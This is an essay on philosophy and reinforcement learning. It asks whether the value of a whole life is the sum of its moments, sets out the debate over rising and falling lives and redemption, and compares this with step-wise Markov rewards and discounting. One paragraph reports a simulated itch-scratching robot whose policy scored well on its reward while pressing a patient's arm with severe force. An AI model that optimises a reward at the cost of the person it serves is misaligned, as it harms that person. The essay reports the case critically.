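# Values about the shape of a whole history, and whether step-by-step rewards can represent them

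## Moments, histories and rewards

People judge a life, a career or a marriage as a whole as well as day by day, and their judgement of the whole often depends on the order of events and on how one led to another. Philosophers of well-being dispute whether the value of the whole is ever more than the sum of the person's well-being at each moment. Reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from numerical rewards, raises a similar question. Engineers normally write a goal as a reward for each step and train the system to maximize the total, so it matters which goals such a total can express.

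### Three everyday cases

A woman loses her savings when the café she opened fails within two years. Suppose she works out what went wrong and uses the lesson to build a successful second café. Or suppose she learns nothing but inherits some money, and is from then on exactly as content as the second café would have made her. The bad years are equally bad in both cases, but in the first they contribute to her later success. In the terms of the philosopher David Velleman's essay *Well-Being and Time* (1991), the second café redeems the failure, while the inheritance offsets it.

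In March a man borrows a friend's bicycle and promises to return it by June. On the first of June he wheels it to the friend's door. If he had owned the bicycle and promised nothing, he would have been giving a present by doing the same thing. He is keeping a promise only because of what he said in March, and nobody could tell that by watching him on the first of June.

Two friends take the same five-day walking holiday in different years. One has rain on the first two days, and the other has rain on the last two. Someone who would rather have the rain first, without expecting any less of it, cares about how the holiday ends as well as how many days are dry.

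These cases require different information. An ordered list of how good each day was is enough to compare the holidays, but not the two lives in the café case, because they could have the same list. For the promise, the list may be irrelevant, since keeping one's word can be worth doing even when it makes nobody's day better.

### Well-being at a time and over a life

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry distinguishes this from aesthetic and moral value. The serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness, but it isn't good for the painting. A gift to charity may be morally good, but that doesn't settle whether giving it was good for the giver. Likewise, in the bicycle example, keeping the promise may be good without benefiting the man who keeps it.

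Momentary well-being is how well a person is faring at one time, and lifetime well-being is how well their life as a whole goes for them. A life can be good overall and still contain terrible months. We make this distinction in ordinary speech when we say that someone is doing well just now, or that she has had a good year or a good life. King draws the same distinction in *Pulling Apart Well-Being at a Time and the Goodness of a Life*, between how a person is faring during a short stretch and how good the whole life is.

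The additive view connects the two. It holds that lifetime well-being is the sum of momentary well-being:

W = w₁ + w₂ + … + w_T

where W is the well-being of the whole life and each w is the person's well-being at one time. Brown, in *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*, first states the view more loosely, as the claim that momentary well-being fully determines lifetime well-being. That wording would also admit a rule that counted later years double, but in reconstructing the debate he works with the sum.

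The view requires only that the values of a life's moments add up to the value of the whole life. It would still hold if someone fixed the value of the whole life first and then divided it among the moments. Velleman means to deny this version too. He allows that a life's value might equal the total value of its moments, but thinks this would ordinarily be an accident.

*How Group Lives Go Well* (2025) describes additivity as a common assumption about welfare that there are reasons to resist. A leading reason is the shape of a life hypothesis, which in Brown's wording holds that the temporal sequence of good and bad times can itself be a valuable feature of a life. Dorsey's *The Significance of a Life's Shape* (2015) gives a rougher version, in which lives are better when momentary well-being goes up than when it goes down.

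### Five weeks in two orders

Suppose a person's well-being is scored each week for five weeks. The scores are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in the rising history and 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 in the falling history. Both sum to 15, so the additive view, applied to five weeks instead of a life, ranks them equal.

The scores have to measure well-being itself, not money, sunshine or other things that produce it. Velleman makes this distinction in discussing the philosopher Michael Slote, who had argued that people prefer goods that come late in life. If a given sum of money does a person more good at sixty than at thirty, the later money deserves a higher score, and preferring it is consistent with adding up the scores. The 5 at the end of the rising history and the 5 at the start of the falling one therefore stand for equally good weeks, with every effect of memory, hope and tiredness already counted. The total of 15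 would also mean very little unless the scale had equal steps, so that going from 1 to 2 is as large an improvement as going from 4 to 5.

### States, actions and returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment over a series of steps. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a loop in which the agent chooses an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent updates its internal state before choosing again. The simplest models assume that the observation reveals the environment's full state, so the agent's state and the environment's state can be treated as the same. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. A history, or trajectory, is the whole sequence of states and actions from start to end.

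For a program that manages someone's calendar, the state each Monday is what the program has on record about the person, and the action is the set of commitments it accepts for the week. Five weeks of these states and actions form a history. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses a more general set-up, in which histories are made of observations and actions, and the policy can depend on everything that has happened so far. This matters when a single observation leaves something out.

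A reward is a number for a step. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a reward function as assigning a number to each possible experience, and the agent's goal as maximising some accumulation of those numbers. The accumulated total for one history is its return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(T−1)r_T

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, that an agent with γ near 0 is short-sighted and one with γ near 1 is far-sighted. When γ is exactly 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. In a task with no last step, that sum can grow without limit, but discounting can prevent this. With γ at 0.9 and no reward above 5, for example, the return can never exceed 50. Because both the environment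 and the policy may involve chance, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average return over all possible histories, weighted by their probabilities.

Now let the calendar program's reward each week be the person's well-being score, and set γ to 0.9.

| Week | Weight | Rising score | Rising, discounted | Falling score | Falling, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 5 | 5.000 |
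| 2 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.800 | 4 | 3.600 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 3 | 2.430 | 3 | 2.430 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 4 | 2.916 | 2 | 1.458 |
| 5 | 0.6561 | 5 | 3.281 | 1 | 0.656 |
| Total | | 15 | 11.43 | 15 | 13.14 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the falling history's return is higher by about 1.72. The third week cancels in the difference between the two returns, which is 4(1 − γ⁴) + 2γ(1 − γ²). This is zero when γ is 1 and positive for every smaller discount factor, so ordinary discounting disagrees both with people who think the rising history is better and with people who think the two are equally good.

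### Rewards with and without memory

A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and at most the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses this definition. A non-Markovian reward depends on earlier parts of the history that the current state does not record.

Whether a reward is Markov depends on what the state contains. The calendar program's reward is Markov as long as the state includes the current week's score. A reward for keeping the promise to return the borrowed bicycle is not Markov if the state on the first of June records only where the man and the bicycle are. The state and action are then the same whether or not he promised in March, so no function of them can reward him only if he did. The reward becomes Markov if "promise outstanding" is added to the state in March and kept there until he returns the bicycle.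 *RM-VLM* (2026) uses this approach, giving an agent extra states that summarise the history of its task.

Researchers sometimes define rewards on histories from the outset, as *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) does. Abel and colleagues give several reasons for concentrating on Markov rewards instead. These rewards are standard in the field and fit the idea of reward as the immediate worth of a state of affairs, while rewards on histories are hard to learn because the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length. If each week gets one of five scores, there are only 5 scores to assign rewards to, but 3,125 possible histories of five weeks and about 2 × 10³⁶ of a year.

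If rewards may depend on the past, their undiscounted sum can represent any utility function that assigns a number to each history. Bowling and colleagues show this by setting the reward for each step to the amount by which that step changes the utility, so that the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. Suppose someone values a history at the total of its weekly scores, plus a bonus of 5 if the latest week was better than the first. The rising history is then worth 20 and the falling one 15. The rewards are 1, 7, 3, 4 and 5 in the rising history, and 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the falling one. The 7 in week two is that week's score of 2 plus the bonus, so calculating it requires the score for week one.

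Requiring a goal to be a sum of rewards rules out little unless each reward must also be Markov. Abel and colleagues proved that there are tasks no Markov reward captures.

### Two questions with one structure

Choosing what to reward an agent for is a question about design, not about how good a life is for the person living it, and a reward need not measure anyone's good. Abel and colleagues describe a designer, Alice, who first decides what the task is and then looks for a signal that will lead a learning agent, Bob, to carry it out. They treat reward as belonging to the second stage. Part of a reward may be there only to help Bob learn. For example, a robot might earn points for approaching a door although there is nothing valuable about standing near one. Similarly, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* defines a utility function on whole histories of states and places it outside the agent.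 The function sets the problem that the designer has to solve, and the finished agent need not represent it.

Numbers for reward and well-being also mean different things. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, while doubling a person's well-being every week would change her life considerably. Abel and Ho say that a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, only through the preferences that all the rewards together represent. A designer may pick a discount factor because it makes learning tractable, but in a theory of what is good for a person, discounting is a substantive claim. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick rejected that claim, holding that a smaller present good should not be preferred to a greater future one.

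A policy can earn a high reward while doing obvious harm. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared methods in which a language model writes reward functions and revises them after seeing how the trained agents behave. In one simulated task, a robot scratches a patient's itch. One trained policy scored well on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. We don't need a theory of well-being to see that the reward was a poor guide to how things went for the patient.

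Some of the confusion between the two questions comes from the word "reward". Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, observe that researchers use it for the intrinsic desirability of a state, for a biological learning signal, for a state's usefulness as a means, and for a goal. In some projects, though, the two questions are connected. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should optimise language models for their users' well-being, which it defines as a person's longer-term functioning and life outcomes, as opposed to a momentary lift in mood. A developer who accepts that definition has to answer the question about value first and then find a training signal to match.

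What the questions share is a structure. Each begins with a whole history and asks how it ranks against others, and in each case there is a tempting simplification, which is to give every step a number of its own and add. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write the assumption behind standard rewards as

U(ξ) = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

where ξ is a sequence of states s and actions a, U is its utility and R is the reward for one step. Put lifetime well-being in place of U and momentary well-being in place of R, and the formula becomes the additive view. Their examples of what such a sum cannot easily express, unless someone chooses with care what each state records, are the desire to keep a promise and the value of narrative coherence. The shared formula doesn't carry conclusions from one field to the other unaided. A proof that no Markov reward yields a certain ranking of histories leaves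 open whether the ranking is a good one, and a philosopher who establishes that rising lives are better has not yet told an engineer what to pay for in week two.

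## Whether a rising life is better than a falling one

Philosophers who think that order matters often compare two lives with the same good and bad times in opposite orders. In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman describes one life that goes from a deprived childhood and a troubled youth to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. In the other, a blissful childhood and early triumphs are followed by disasters in midlife and a miserable old age. He thinks most people would call the rising life better, but the additive view implies that the two lives are equally good.

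### Two lives with the same total

Velleman's argument has three premises. First, a rising life and a falling life could contain equal sums of momentary well-being, since each period in one can be as happy as a matching period in the other, such as retirement in the rising life and childhood in the falling one. Second, the rising life is still better for the person who lives it. Third, the additive view implies that lives with equal sums are equally good. If all three are true, the additive view is false.

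Temkin (2009), in *Aggregation within lives*, argues more generally that adding is often an implausible way to value a life. Dorsey quotes an example in which Temkin puts numbers on the mirrored lives. He divides each life into five twenty-year stretches, with levels of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 in the rising life and the same levels in reverse order in the falling one. Both add up to 250. If the falling life ended at 12 instead of 10, its total would be 252, and the additive view would rank it above the rising life.

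Most of the dispute is about the premise that the rising life is better. Velleman means that it is better for the person, not that it makes a better story. He adds that his argument doesn't depend on everyone agreeing, because even people who doubt the premise should find it reasonable, whereas the additive view rules it out in advance. This fallback is weaker than it looks, because a reasonable judgement can still be false, and an additive theorist only has to say that the premise is false.

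An additive theorist may also suspect that people who prefer the rising life haven't accepted that the totals are equal. Perhaps they assume that adults feel joy and misery more keenly than children do. Velleman thinks that if we asked these people for a reason, they would appeal to the trend and say that a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse, other things being equal. But the reason people give is poor evidence of what they have silently assumed, and sceptics have since suggested more specific assumptions they might be making.

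Velleman's second argument concerns childhood. Suppose a person's well-being can be anywhere from −100 to 100 each year, and she lives to seventy-five. Fifteen childhood years at 50 add up to 750, so her lifetime total must end up between −5,250 and 6,750. Fifteen years at −50 would have left it between −6,750 and 5,250. On the additive view, a good childhood permanently raises both the best and the worst that her life can come to, and a bad one permanently lowers them. Velleman finds this hard to believe. After the first few chapters of a biography, we know how well the subject fared as a child, but we don't think those chapters have limited how good or bad the life might turn out to be.

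The additive theorist can reply that the two ranges overlap almost completely, so childhood determines very little. The argument also doesn't especially support the view that rising lives are better, because a theory that used the same sum and added a small bonus for improvement would still let a happy childhood raise the range. To avoid this result, a theory must let later events change how much the childhood counts. Velleman holds such a theory, but it goes well beyond the claim that order matters.

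### Three explanations of the preference

Michael Slote's explanation is that later goods count for more. He compares a politician who gains power late, after years out of office, with one who holds the same office when young and never regains it. He thinks we naturally see the late success as more fortunate. We could represent the extra weight on later goods by multiplying Temkin's five levels by 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, which gives the rising life 320 and the falling life 280. Fletcher, in *All's Well That Ends Well*, instead reads Slote as giving extra weight to the prime of life and less to childhood and old age. On that reading, a rising life is better only if more of its good years fall in the prime.

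Velleman agrees with Slote about the two politicians but rejects Slote's explanation. He imagines asking a politician who knows nothing else about his life whether he would rather have his ten years of success in his thirties or his fifties. Velleman expects him to be indifferent, or even to prefer his thirties. The politician starts to care when he learns that the late success would follow a slow rise and the early one would come just before a collapse. This is a good objection to the idea that lateness alone makes a benefit more valuable, but it rests on a guess about what the politician would choose.

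Frances Kamm and Joshua Glasgow think that gains and losses matter in themselves. Glasgow thinks that someone who falls from a high level of well-being to a low one suffers the loss as well as the low level. One of Kamm's reasons for preferring a rise is that decline shows how vulnerable good things are within life, whereas if a life ends at its highest point, only death takes the good away. Fletcher quotes her as holding that rises are better than declines even when the later good doesn't redeem the earlier bad.

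In the simplest version of this view, each change in well-being from one period to the next adds k times its own size to the value of the life. The changes in between cancel, which leaves

W = w₁ + w₂ + … + w_T + k(w_T − w₁)

With k at 0.1, Temkin's rising life is worth 258 and his falling life 242. The formula simplifies Glasgow's view, since he thinks the speed of a change matters as well as its size, but it is enough to show that such a view adds weight to the last period and takes the same amount from the first.

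Velleman and Dorsey hold the relational view, on which the shape of a life is only a sign of something else that is good, the relations between its events. Slote's late-blooming politician could have enjoyed the same improvement by winning the lottery and retiring, but his years of toil would not have contributed to it, as they would have to an election victory. The scores for each period could be the same either way, as in the café case. Dorsey thinks the relations that matter are mainly those that make events part of a successful long-term project, though other relational theorists choose different ones.

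A person could accept all three explanations at once. Dorsey asks whether each would be enough by itself to account for our judgements, and uses four cases to argue that only the relational view would be.

### Dorsey's four cases

In the lost weekend, Dorsey has a great time watching football at a friend's house on Friday and drinks too much. He feels awful on Saturday and only slightly better on Sunday. In the found weekend, he drinks too much on Thursday, feels awful on Friday and slightly better on Saturday, and then has a great time watching football on Sunday. Both weekends have the same highs and lows from Friday to Sunday. Dorsey sees no difference in value between them, but if later goods count for more, or if gains are good in themselves, the found weekend must be better.

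Someone might reply that shape matters only over a whole life. Dorsey answers by imagining people whose whole lives last from Friday to Sunday. It still seems wrong to him that the rising weekend is better. Glasgow accepts that the found weekend is better, and also thinks that very small gains and losses may have effects too small for us to notice. That is a fair defence, and not everyone shares Dorsey's judgement. Someone who wants the rain at the start of a five-day walking holiday has the kind of preference that Dorsey finds implausible.

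Dorsey's second case removes everything except pleasure. Two people spend their lives attached to machines that stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains. One machine starts at neutral and increases the pleasure twice a year, and the other starts high and reduces it at the same rate, so both people get the same total. Dorsey cannot see how the timing of the pleasure could matter. This case is harder for Glasgow than the weekends, because the rise is large and lasts a lifetime, so he can't say its effect is too small to notice. He suspects instead that such an artificial life distorts our judgement. He would rather compare two final years of life, one improving and one worsening, in which the change has no meaning in the person's story. He judges the improving year to be better.

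In the third case, two people succeed at everything they set out to do and drink a glass of red wine each week. Over the years, one enjoys the wine slightly less and the other slightly more, though their total enjoyment is the same. Dorsey finds it implausible that the second life is better. But the case is a poor test of whether gains matter at all, because the difference is too small for anyone's intuitions to detect. If the wine moves each person's well-being by one point over a lifetime, the formula with k at 0.1 adds a tenth of a point to the second life and takes a tenth from the first.

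The last case compares two real sporting careers. Jack McKeon never played major-league baseball. He became a manager, had moderate success for decades, and won the World Series with the Florida Marlins in his seventies. John Riggins was an American football player whose career peaked at thirty-three with a famous Super Bowl touchdown, and he later became a regional sports broadcaster. Dorsey assumes that McKeon's well-being rose over his life and that Riggins's fell after its early peak. He says that the rise gives us no reason to favour McKeon's life, because each man peaked at the right time for his chosen career. Kamm and Glasgow could reply that there is a reason, but that it is slight and easily obscured by the many other differences between the men. The case still shows that a falling life can be a full success, which the relational view explains without ad hoc assumptions.

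Fletcher challenges the relational view with the case of children with life-limiting conditions, who live too briefly to complete projects or redeem early hardships. It still seems better to him for such a life to improve than to get worse. If he is right, valuable relations between events can't be the whole explanation. Dorsey's judgement about the pleasure machines supports the relational view, but neither philosopher offers much to persuade a reader who doesn't share his reaction.

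### Explaining the preference away

Other philosophers think the preference for rising lives is a mistake, or is really a preference for something else. Fred Feldman defends hedonism, the view that how well a life goes depends on the pleasure and pain in it. Hersch and Weltman set out his argument as a dilemma in *It's Not the Slope that Matters*. If people notice that their lives are improving or declining, they will be pleased or upset by it, so the rising and falling lives will not have equal totals of pleasure and pain. If they don't notice, it's hard to believe that the shape made any difference to them.

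Feldman also suggests two ways we might get confused. We may enjoy contemplating a rising life and mistake our own pleasure for the pleasure of living it. Or we may see that such a life makes the world better and conclude that it is better for the person living it, when its value might be more like that of a beautiful object.

Glasgow replies that the dilemma leaves out people who notice the shape of their lives and care about it, but whose moments are still equally good overall. A hedonist will insist that those lives are equally good too, so this reply restates the disagreement. Dorsey tries to answer with an example, comparing O. J. Simpson, the football star who ended up in prison, with J. O. Nospmis, an invented woman who leaves prison and becomes a celebrated basketball coach. Suppose Simpson doesn't mind that he was once better off, and suffers only because of his present circumstances.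 Dorsey still thinks Nospmis's life has something good that Simpson's lacks. But Nospmis built her success out of a terrible start, so readers who agree with him may be responding to that turnaround rather than to the upward slope.

The suggestion that we confuse good lives with good stories is less convincing. A fall from greatness can make an excellent tragedy, as Fletcher points out, but people who admire the story don't usually want the life. If we were simply judging lives as stories, we would probably rate falling lives much higher than we do.

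Hersch and Weltman offer a subtler explanation, using Benjamin Button, F. Scott Fitzgerald's character who is born old and grows younger, and an imagined twin who ages normally. The twin, Forwards Button, gets 2 units of well-being in infancy, 5 in childhood, 10 in young adulthood, 15 in middle age and 20 in old age. Backwards Button gets the same amounts in reverse order. Each life contains 52 units, so the two are equally good if only the total matters.

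But at any point partway through, Forwards Button has more to look forward to. After young adulthood, for example, he has 35 units still to come and Backwards Button has 7. If Backwards Button could switch at that point to the rest of Forwards Button's life, his total would be 20 + 15 + 10 + 15 + 20, or 80. Hersch and Weltman argue that we are right to want such a switch because it gives us more well-being. The resulting life is V-shaped, so its appeal can't be that it rises throughout.

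*Old Age and the Preference for the Future* discusses Derek Parfit's observation that people would rather have had a great deal of pain in the past, even ten times as much, than have a smaller amount still to come. At every stage, Forwards Button has more of his worse times behind him. This preference can make a rising life more attractive to the person living it, even if the life is no better as a whole. Parfit thought we would be better off without the preference, since we could then enjoy looking back as much as looking forward and would have less to regret in growing old.

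These are plausible accounts of how a rising life looks to someone partway through it. They work less well for Velleman's example, because he asks about finished lives. A reader comparing two biographies has no future well-being to hope for, and a person about to die has none either. Hersch and Weltman treat the deathbed as one more moment within a life, from which we can still be glad that the worst is long past. That gladness may explain some of the preference for a rising life, but hope for better things to come can no longer explain any of it.

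They also give an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's point of view. A falling life contains losses, but a rising life lacks early goods that the falling life has. If losing a good job is regrettable, so is never getting one, and the two Buttons have equal amounts to regret. Glasgow has to explain why losing something is worse than missing out on it for just as long. Appealing to how bad loss feels doesn't settle the matter, because people also grieve over missed opportunities, and any extra pain would already count in the momentary scores.

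### Making the start worse

We can give a life an upward slope by making its early years worse, as well as by making its later years better. Fletcher imagines parents who can't affect how well their child's adult life will go. They move from Nice Town to Underwhelming Town so that the childhood will be a little worse and the life will slope upwards. He thinks they have no reason at all to do this. Similarly, a successful old person who can't remember her youth has no reason to hope that it was horrible.

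If improvement is good in itself, there must be some reason to make the start of a life worse. Glasgow's best answer is that the harm always outweighs this reason, since he suggests that the value of a shape might always be smaller than the difference between its first and last moments. In the simple formula, this means that k is less than 1. With k at 0.1, lowering the first period by 10 reduces the sum by 10 and adds only 1 to the value of the shape. Fletcher objects that any loss of momentary well-being, however tiny, would then outweigh the value of shape, which would be a strange coincidence. But the formula does not imply this. With the same k, if Temkin's falling life ends at 12, it has the larger sum but is worth 244.2, while the rising life is worth 258. Part of Fletcher's objection remains, because it seems there should be no reason to spoil a childhood, even an outweighed one.

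He also directs the objection at the relational view, but it is weaker there. A dull childhood in Underwhelming Town does nothing to bring about the later good years, so the life improves over time without the relation that such improvement normally indicates.

Fletcher himself proposes that well-being at the end of a life counts for more than well-being at any other point. If we give the last of Temkin's periods an extra tenth of its value, the rising life is worth 259 and the falling one 251. Making the start worse no longer raises the total, because the first period keeps its full weight. The proposal also covers lives that are too short for projects, and he argues that it fits how we treat animals. Suppose one vet gives dogs a painful vaccination in mid-life and a painless death, and another gives a painless vaccination and a death as painful as the first vet's vaccination. Fletcher thinks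 a loving owner has some reason to choose the first vet, even if the dog would forget the vaccination at once. But his view still favours the person on the rising pleasure machine, so it won't satisfy anyone who agrees with Dorsey about that case.

### Two senses of "shape"

Part of the disagreement may come from an ambiguity. Campbell (2014), in *When the Shape of a Life Matters*, points out that "the shape of a life" can refer to two curves. One, which he calls the first-order shape, shows how a person is doing over time in basic goods such as happiness and knowledge. The other shows momentary well-being, which counts everything that is good or bad for the person at each time.

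Campbell accepts that the first-order shape can matter, and thinks it can matter at particular times. If we knew that a happy child's fortunes would decline for the rest of her life, we could already call her unfortunate in that respect, even though she was doing well overall. He expects this effect to be small compared with the effect of happiness and knowledge themselves.

The shape of the full curve, by contrast, can't be good or bad for anyone at any particular time. If having exactly Charlie Chaplin's curve of momentary well-being benefited a person at some time, Chaplin himself must have received that benefit at some time. If his curve already includes the benefit, he has that curve partly because of a benefit he gets from having it, which is circular. If it doesn't, adding the benefit changes the curve, and he no longer has the one that was supposed to benefit him.

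The full curve of a person's well-being might still be good or bad for their life as a whole, even if it isn't good or bad for them at any particular time. Campbell doubts that this idea makes sense. He imagines getting a note that warns you of a very serious harm that isn't bad for you now and won't be bad for you at any other moment. You might reasonably stop worrying about it. But this reassurance comes from checking each moment separately, which would miss a harm to the whole life. The case against the full curve mattering at particular times is much stronger than the case against it mattering to the whole life.

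In his thought experiment, Velleman asks us to keep total momentary well-being equal between two lives, but he describes those lives through things like deprivation, triumph and disaster. If a decline in circumstances also makes the person slightly worse off at particular times, two lives that mirror each other in basic goods will not have equal totals. Someone could then prefer the rising life and keep the additive view. Dorsey also thinks this preference is compatible with the additive view, because he allows relations between events to affect how good each moment is.

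### Temporal neutrality

Temporal neutrality is the principle that when a good or bad time comes in a life makes no difference, of itself, to how much it adds to the life's value. Sidgwick and John Rawls both defended it. The additive view implies temporal neutrality, but someone can accept temporal neutrality and reject the additive view. On Velleman's view, for example, a victory may be worth more because it rewards earlier work, and this can be true whether the victory comes at thirty or at seventy.

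Slote's preference for later goods plainly conflicts with neutrality, and little supports it once we separate the timing of a success from what led up to it. Dorsey argues that Kamm and Glasgow's view also conflicts with neutrality, because it gives you a reason to benefit your older self rather than your younger self so that your life improves. Their view is still defensible if improvement is only a small consideration that could decide between lives with nearly equal totals. But its main support is the judgement that meaningless improvements are good, which Dorsey rejects, and it also implies that there is a reason, however weak, to make childhoods worse.

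The claim that shape can be a sign of something valuable has held up better, and it doesn't require a bias towards later times. Even Hersch and Weltman accept that rising lives often have features we are right to want. The claim is modest, though, because a relational theorist given only the scores for the rising and falling five-week histories would want to know what happened in those weeks before saying which was better.

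## Redemption and the relations between events

A later event redeems an earlier misfortune when it makes the misfortune detract less from the person's life as a whole. Offsetting the misfortune only requires the later event to add some good of its own. Redemption is one relation between events that could make a rising history better than a falling one. Philosophers disagree about what it requires, how much it is worth, and whether it gives people a reason to continue with projects they would otherwise abandon.

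### Two marriages and an encyclopedia

In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman compares two lives that each begin with ten troubled years of marriage. In one, you divorce and immediately remarry happily, and you regard the first marriage as a dead loss. In the other, the first marriage matures into a happy one, and you regard the troubled years as the foundation of your happiness. You are equally well off at every moment in both lives, but Velleman thinks the second is better.

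This might be because the divorce frustrates your desire for the first marriage to succeed. To test this explanation, Velleman supposes that you also had an equally strong desire to start afresh with someone else, but never acted on it. Each ending now fulfils one of your old desires and frustrates the other. He still prefers the ending in which the marriage you worked at succeeds, and concludes that what matters is having your efforts rewarded. The philosopher Peter Railton objected that this leaves out a further desire for a life in which effort is rewarded. Velleman replied that such a life would be better even for someone who lacked that desire.

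Velleman makes a similar point about learning. One person suffers a misfortune and learns from it, while another suffers the same misfortune and then benefits just as much from reading an encyclopedia. On the additive view, the two are equally well off. Velleman thinks the reading only offsets the misfortune, whereas the lesson redeems it.

This is puzzling, because a misfortune that teaches a lesson is a means to knowledge, and we don't normally count the value of a means on top of the value of its end. If we did, we should pursue every goal by the longest route, to collect the most instrumental value. Velleman answers that the misfortune's usefulness changes its meaning in the story of the life. It was just as bad at the time, but it no longer spoils the life as it did before.

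A simpler explanation is that we are likely to repeat our own mistakes, so lessons about them are especially useful. Velleman replies that we value these lessons even when we know we can't repeat the mistake, and that we also value learning from illnesses and freak accidents. His reply shows that usefulness isn't our only conscious reason, but we may still have learned to value such lessons because they are usually useful, and keep valuing them when they aren't.

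### Why an ordered list is not enough

Suppose that each troubled year of marriage scores −2 and each of the thirty happy years that follow scores 4. Both of Velleman's lives then have the same list of scores, which adds up to 100. Any rule that calculates the value of a life from this list alone must give both lives the same value, even if it gives extra weight to later years, rewards improvement or counts the last year twice.

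This is why Velleman says no algorithm could compute a life's value from amounts of momentary well-being, even an algorithm that took their order into account. If the two lives differ in value and we have scored their moments correctly, he must be right. A critic has to deny one of those assumptions. Some philosophers deny the second because they think later events can change how well someone was doing earlier.

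Velleman compares the value of a life with the justice of a distribution. We can work out whether a distribution is just from the size of the shares if justice depends only on their proportions, but we also have to know what people did if it depends on what they deserve. He thinks lives are like the second case, and adds that some bad turns in a life may be impossible to make up for with any amount of happiness at other times. This further claim doesn't follow from the argument about lists, because redemption could get its value from facts that the list leaves out and still be worth trading for a certain amount of happiness.

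In *Meaningfulness and Time*, Kauppinen uses four invented lives to distinguish the story of a life from the order of its good and bad times. Maria grows up in a lower-middle-class family with an alcoholic father and a sick mother, and works her way up to become a leading scientist. James, a night janitor, finds ten million dollars beside two dead drug dealers and spends the next decade enjoying it. Joan, who was born rich, founds a clinic for the poor in Africa, sees soldiers destroy it and ends up in a dull, badly paid job. Harry, also born rich, parties until his father's fraud is exposed, then becomes a janitor. Maria's and James's lives get better in the same way, and Joan's and Harry's get worse in the same way.

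Kauppinen ranks Maria's life first, followed by Joan's, James's and Harry's. He therefore places a falling life above a rising one with the same total. He asks readers to ignore benefits to other people, but that is difficult in Joan's case, and readers who agree with him may do so partly because they admire her. The comparison between Maria and James is a little more reliable because much of Maria's story concerns her own work, though she too helps her family and her students.

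### What redemption requires

Liu (2024) argues in *Prudential Redemption and Its Significance* that a misfortune can cause something good without being redeemed by it. In one of Liu's examples, Ayumi leaves her family and friends and moves to Los Angeles to write songs. Eight years after her debut, she is still unknown and works part-time in a coffee shop, where she meets Sergio. They share a love of the outdoors and have a long and meaningful relationship. She wouldn't have met him if she hadn't moved, but the relationship doesn't redeem what she gave up for music. It would redeem her sacrifice slightly if they often played the guitar together, and becoming a music teacher would redeem it more.

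Liu therefore requires a link between the bad event and the good one, such as a lesson or a skill. The person must have gained it through whatever made the earlier event bad, or through what caused that event. The later good must also either have been impossible without it or be good partly because of it. For example, Ding handles quarrels with his wife so badly that they divorce. He learns to be more conciliatory, which wins him a promotion and eventually a successful career. The failed marriage is redeemed even though the later success is in his career.

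Liu's definition of redemption seems too harsh because of the word "indispensable". Suppose a student fails one exam because she stayed up all night and another because she started revising too late. She learns both lessons and passes her final, though either lesson alone would have been enough. Neither lesson was indispensable, so on Liu's definition neither failure is redeemed.

Liu also proposes a way to measure the effect. A redeemed event is still as bad as it was at the time, but has less weight in the value of the whole life. If a misfortune scores −20 and a later success scores 30, the success offsets the misfortune and the total is 10. If the success also half redeems the misfortune, the −20 counts as −10 and the total is 20. Velleman writes as if redemption cancels the −20 entirely, which would make the total 30. Liu regards this as a special case, and degrees of redemption fit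 Ayumi's story better.

### The Narrative Calculus

Kauppinen (2014), in *The Narrative Calculus*, offers a more general account of how events contribute to a good life story. He takes stories to be about people pursuing goals over time and what comes of their efforts. The narrative value of an event, NV(e), is the product of three factors:

NV(e) = contribution to the person's goals × value of those goals × how far success is deserved

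The contribution can be positive or negative, and the person may adopt the goals only later. The second factor is how valuable the goals are apart from the story, so a lifetime of successfully counting blades of grass scores very low. A person deserves success, in a nonmoral sense, to the extent that it comes from exercising her own capacities, such as intelligence and self-control, rather than from luck. The narrative value of a period, or of a whole life, is the sum of the values of its events.

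Suppose two pianists each have ten practice sessions before a concert. Every session contributes 0.1 to a goal worth 50. The first pianist works out the difficult passages for herself, so her desert is 0.8. The second mostly follows her teacher's instructions, so hers is 0.2. The table also shows what happens if either pianist injures her wrist, which sets the goal back by 0.3.

| Event | Contribution | Value of goal | Desert | Narrative value |
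|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session, first pianist | 0.1 | 50 | 0.8 | 4 |
| One session, second pianist | 0.1 | 50 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Injury, first pianist | −0.3 | 50 | 0.8 | −12 |
| Injury, second pianist | −0.3 | 50 | 0.2 | −3 |

The ten sessions are worth 40 to the first pianist and 10 to the second. Desert multiplies losses as well as gains, so the first pianist also has more to lose from an injury.

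These numbers are only illustrative. Kauppinen says there is no algorithm for assigning them, and offers the formula as a heuristic for comparing options. An event's contribution is especially hard to measure. In the example, the ten contributions add up to 1, as if the sessions shared the credit for the concert. If missing any one session would have ruined the concert, we might instead give each session a contribution of 1, and the first pianist's total would be 400. Kauppinen doubts that we can measure contribution by how much an event raises the chance of success, and relies on an intuitive understanding of it.

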